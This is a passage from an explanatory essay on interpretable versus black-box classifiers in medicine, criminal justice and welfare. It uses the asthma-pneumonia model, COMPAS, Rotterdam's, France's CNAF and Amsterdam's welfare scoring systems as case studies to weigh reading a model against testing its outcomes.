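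That criterion is better than the words "clear and meaningful" alone, and it fits the Court's reasoning in CK's case, but it is demanding. BEUC would like the explanation to help people discover whether the system used biased data or lacked proper validation. A claimant could hardly learn this from a short letter about two facts, and a letter that covered all of it might confuse its readers, as the model diagrams confused many of Bell and colleagues' participants. An auditor or a regulator, who can examine the data and many decisions at once, is better placed to answer some of these questions.

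The law could keep its open wording and still require evidence of understandability. Article 13 already requires providers to report an accuracy figure and the metric behind it, but does not itself set a minimum. A guideline could treat understandability the same way. The office could run the letter test suggested earlier and report, for instance, that 29 of 40 volunteers found the wrong fact and 17 could say whether correcting it would change the result. Courts and regulators could then decide whether those results were good enough for a decision about someone's income.

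## What did inspection of real classifiers in sensitive settings reveal?

Doctors, researchers and journalists have inspected classifiers used in hospitals, courts and benefit offices, some with access to the full model and others with only its outputs.

| Classifier | Form | Features | What people could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | Additive, with curves and pairs | 46 | The whole model and its data (its developers) |
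| COMPAS, risk of a new arrest | Secret | More than 130 | Scores and later arrests |
| Rotterdam, welfare fraud | 500 decision trees | 315 | Model, code and, by accident, training data |
| French benefits score | Logistic regression | 17 and 11 | Code and weights, since January 2026 |
| Amsterdam, welfare applications | Additive, with curves | 15 | Code, documents and results by group |

### Asthma and pneumonia

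In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions compared ways to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. Another method learned if-then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

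The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that kept their death rate low.

Nobody could see what the neural network had learned, but the researchers assumed it had picked up the same pattern from the same data. They knew ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without those patients. They rejected it because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could change.

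Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalized additive model with a term for each of the 46 features and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and would investigate before changing the terms.

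The chart for heart rate also revealed a gap in the records. Its curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where no patient had a recorded rate. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was 0, apparently because staff entered 0 when the rate was normal or when they had not measured it.

An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model adds its terms together, so the change doesn't affect the others. The expert still has to judge how large the new effect should be, because the data do not show how these patients would have fared at home.

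Ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. The model had correctly learned from its data what happens to patients when hospitals treat them. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

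This model's developers could follow it and knew enough medicine to find the asthma effect suspicious, but they did not test whether other doctors would notice it. They also trained a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, so they examined its predictions for three patients and showed only the six most important terms for each. They could easily have missed a misleading term that affected few patients.

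### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, and American courts use it in decisions about bail and parole. Its formula is secret, but the news organisation ProPublica tested it without the formula by comparing its scores with later arrests. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

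ProPublica also fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded from its weights that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018) rejects that conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the linear model could give race a weight even if COMPAS never uses it. The outputs showed that errors fell unequally on the two groups, but not which features caused this.

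Rudin describes two other problems. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and judges may not know this. They are supposed to combine the charge with the score, which is hard without knowing what the score includes. Clerks also make mistakes when they enter the data. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

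Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues trained a rule list for the same task, using an algorithm that searches for the best possible list:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
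4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS. It needs three facts, so at the same error rate only about 3% of forms would contain a mistake. However, a mistake in one of three facts is more likely to change the result.

Anyone who reads the list can see that a man of 19 with no record gets a prediction of arrest, while a man of 21 with no record does not. A defence lawyer could object to that in court on the policy question of whether courts should hold someone's age and sex against them. Like COMPAS, the list predicts arrests rather than crimes, a problem that reading it doesn't reveal. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, both models will rate that group as riskier.

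In 2018, Rudin saw no sign that such results had slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models. Nobody had found a way to make money from a list that anyone can copy, and Rudin thought only policy could overcome that obstacle.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a classifier to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Officials investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some investigations were document checks, while others included home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

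Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years obtaining the system. The city released the source code, the list of features with their importance, its own evaluations and finally the trained model. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but then accidentally included the data in a file of charts it sent. The records had no names and no labels showing who had actually broken a rule.

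The model consists of 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. Each tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the program adds up their values to get a score. A person can follow one tree but can't keep track of all 500, which together ask up to 4,500 questions on 315 features. The journalists therefore treated the model much like a black box that they could query freely. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and compared the scores.

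When only gender differed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. Compared with the profile of a single Dutch man, a profile combining several traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged.

These experiments show what the model does with a feature, but not whether it is wrong to do so. Without the labels, the journalists could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. They did find other faults in the data and the city's documents:

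- Age was by far the most important feature, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.
- About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients.
- The label "fraud" also covered unintentional violations.
- Many recipients had the language code 0, and the city did not know what it meant.

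The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigated people who had broken a rule, that share was about 32%.

Lighthouse Reports and the city both date the system's suspension to 2021, before the journalists had the model, so the investigation did not end it. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, however, write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued it in 2023, after the journalists' report. An article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says outside auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could produce biased results.

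Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have recognised the biases before using the model by examining its input categories. The case supports this, since Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already named fluency in Dutch as a feature that might lead to discrimination, a concern anyone could have raised from a list of features. The city had also written code to test whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but confirmed that nobody had used the code.

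### The French benefits score

Each month CNAF, the French agency for family benefits, pays 13.8 million households and gives each a risk score. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks. These checks made up less than 1% of all checks but 46% of home visits and other on-site inspections.

CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and put its source code online, which it describes as a first. It chose logistic regression to keep the model readable, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The model estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Unlike Rotterdam, CNAF trained its model on a random sample of 12,000 households, so earlier suspicions did not determine which households were in the training data.

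The published weights are odds ratios. The odds are the probability of such an overpayment divided by the probability of none, and each feature multiplies them by a fixed number. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the reasoning is additive. For example, receiving between €200 and €1,400 a month, having a child over 19, and having a child who is a student each multiply the odds by 1.5. A household with all three has 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times the odds of an otherwise identical household with none. If the risk were 10% for the household with none, it would be about 27% for the household with all three.

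Two such formulas apply now because France has begun to fill in claimants' income declarations automatically. A formula with 17 features covers the months before this change, and one with 11 covers the months after it. The score is the average of their results, weighted by the number of months each covers. For a score calculated at the start of January 2026, most households would have 14 months under the first formula and 10 under the second. The first formula will disappear in March 2027.

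A claimant's adviser with a spreadsheet could follow this, although most claimants probably could not. Reading the weights can also reveal possible problems that an accuracy figure would not. In the second formula, the score rises by a factor of 2.9 if a claimant has lowered the automatic income figure in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the agency's specialists have not checked the correction. A claimant could therefore get a higher risk score for correcting wages that an employer reported wrongly.

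Publication has not settled the legal dispute. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to stop the scoring, according to a brief by La Quadrature du Net, the digital-rights group that leads the case. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that a year later the French ombudsperson sent the court an opinion confirming serious discrimination. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring. CNAF (2026) confirmed in April that it was using the new model.

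Both sides have now seen the new formula, and they agree on what the model does but not on whether the agency should be allowed to do it. In its response to the court, La Quadrature du Net (2026) still calls the model discriminatory. CNAF accepts that the score selects low-income households more often than wealthier ones, but argues that this is unavoidable because the benefits most prone to overpayment depend on income. It adds that households with no income are selected less often than those with a low income.

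The formula also does not show how inspectors use the score. They receive a list of households ranked by risk and may depart from it. CNAF's ethics committee, in minutes published by CNAF (2025), warned that if the score largely determines whom inspectors check, a court might treat the choice as an automated decision even though a person makes it. The committee also expected a debate about replacing the score with random checks. CNAF plans to record how many high-scoring households its inspectors leave unchecked, which would provide better evidence of how much the score determines their choices than the source code can.

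### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator. It was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that did slightly better than other interpretable classifiers in Billa and colleagues' benchmark. None of its 15 features recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background.

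Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (June 2025) describes how the city promptly released its code and documents but could not legally share applicants' records. The city instead ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

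The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but the direction of the difference depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last, its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. No adjustment can equalise all four measures when the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigation. In these data, about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications were labelled as needing it. The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation.

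The city chose to equalise the second measure. It reweighted past cases in training according to the applicant's nationality and the result of the investigation. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the difference. But when the city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but did not find problems at a noticeably higher rate than the caseworkers had. The city abandoned the model that November.

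One cause was probably that the threshold was too low, since more than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had changed direction.

The model's readable form could not show how it treated different nationalities. A chart of each feature's effect shows how the score changes with that feature, and nationality was not a feature. The city found the differences by counting errors in each group, which required knowing applicants' nationality and the results of the investigations.

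### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, and that they need not lose accuracy. The claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, like the columns of a benefits file. On such data, Rudin writes, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. A readable model can even improve accuracy, because people notice errors in the data and correct them before training the next version. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

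The results of Caruana and colleagues mostly support this. They report the AUC, the ranking measure that appeared earlier as AUROC.

| Method | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

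The additive models matched or beat the two black boxes on both tasks. But the readmission model needed thousands of terms, so it was far too large to read despite its additive form. Logistic regression, the simplest method, was noticeably worse at predicting readmission. It had also scored lower than a neural network on another pneumonia dataset in the 1990s, 0.77 against 0.86.

How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on how strictly a model's form and size are limited. Jo and colleagues' decision trees, for example, were about 4 percentage points less accurate than complex models. For images, Rudin acknowledges that deep learning performs much better than older methods but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy.

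Rudin also allows that some high-stakes tasks may require a black box, but had not yet encountered such a task. That experience is a reason to try an interpretable model first, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be good enough. In the welfare cases, Rotterdam's model performed poorly despite its 500 trees, and Amsterdam's readable model barely improved on the city's caseworkers. An office could therefore check whether either kind of model is worth using before it compares them. CNAF plans to do this by comparing its score with random selection and with a rule that picks the households that receive the most money.

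### Could people have found the faults without reading the models?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that the demand for interpretable algorithms is misdirected. The word "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and people usually want interpretability for some further purpose. They may want to know that a decision is justified, that a system does not discriminate, or that someone can correct its errors. They can often pursue these aims directly. For instance, a record of good results can justify relying on a classifier, and a comparison of outcomes can reveal discrimination. Krishnan thinks that people who treat interpretability as the problem itself, rather than as one possible solution, overlook other solutions.

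The complaint about meaning is much weaker once a definition states which forms of reasoning it allows and how large a model may be. Judging the argument about aims requires looking at what people found and how they found it.

| Fault or disputed choice | Where it lay | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma seems to protect patients | Data shaped by past treatment | They read a rule and, later, a chart |
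| Normal heart rates recorded as 0 | Coding of the data | They read a chart |
| Unequal errors in COMPAS | Cause unclear | They compared scores with later arrests |
| Too few young people in Rotterdam | Selection of training data | They compared the data with the population |
| Penalty for poor Dutch in Rotterdam | Choice of features | They read the feature list and ran experiments |
| Too many flags in Amsterdam | Threshold | They ran a pilot |
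| Reversed bias in Amsterdam | Cause unclear | They counted errors by group |
| Higher French scores for corrected incomes | Policy | They can read it in the published weights |

Krishnan is largely right about discrimination. ProPublica found unequal errors in a secret model, and Amsterdam used the same method to find them in a readable one. Neither could have found them just by reading the formula. Few of these faults came from the way a model calculated its scores, so a more readable model trained on the same data and labels would have had most of them too.

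The asthma case is the best reply to Krishnan. A conference abstract on the pneumonia work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the old neural network had probably also learned the misleading effects of chest pain and heart disease. The researchers did not know this at the time because their rule learner had found only the asthma rule. They discovered the other effects later, in the additive model's charts.

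Changing one feature at a time in the neural network, as the journalists later did in Rotterdam, would probably have exposed the asthma effect within 46 experiments, so Krishnan could argue that the pneumonia researchers did not strictly need a readable model. But such tests can miss the effects of combinations, because a black box may combine features in any way and opposite effects can cancel out in the average, as they did for the two registers. Rotterdam's 315 features form 49,455 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. Lighthouse Reports used interviews and its earlier results to choose which combinations to test, and acknowledged that it could not test them all. The readable pneumonia model consists entirely of 46 curves and 10 pairs, so a reader who has examined all 56 charts knows that no other combination can affect the score.

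A readable model is therefore most useful for finding errors that nobody suspects, provided it is small enough to read in full and its readers know the subject. It also makes errors easier to correct. The doctors' hospital could set one term to zero, but the owners of a neural network would have to retrain it and then check whether the correction had caused new problems.

An agency that wants to justify using a classifier at all needs evidence of results, and Amsterdam's pilot provided it more convincingly than any formula could. Such evidence is of little use to a person who wants a justification for one decision. If two in three investigations in Rotterdam found nothing, that was a reason to question the system, but a particular recipient could not learn from it whether the city had relied on a wrong record. To find out, the recipient would have needed to know that the model had flagged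 them and which recorded facts had raised their score.
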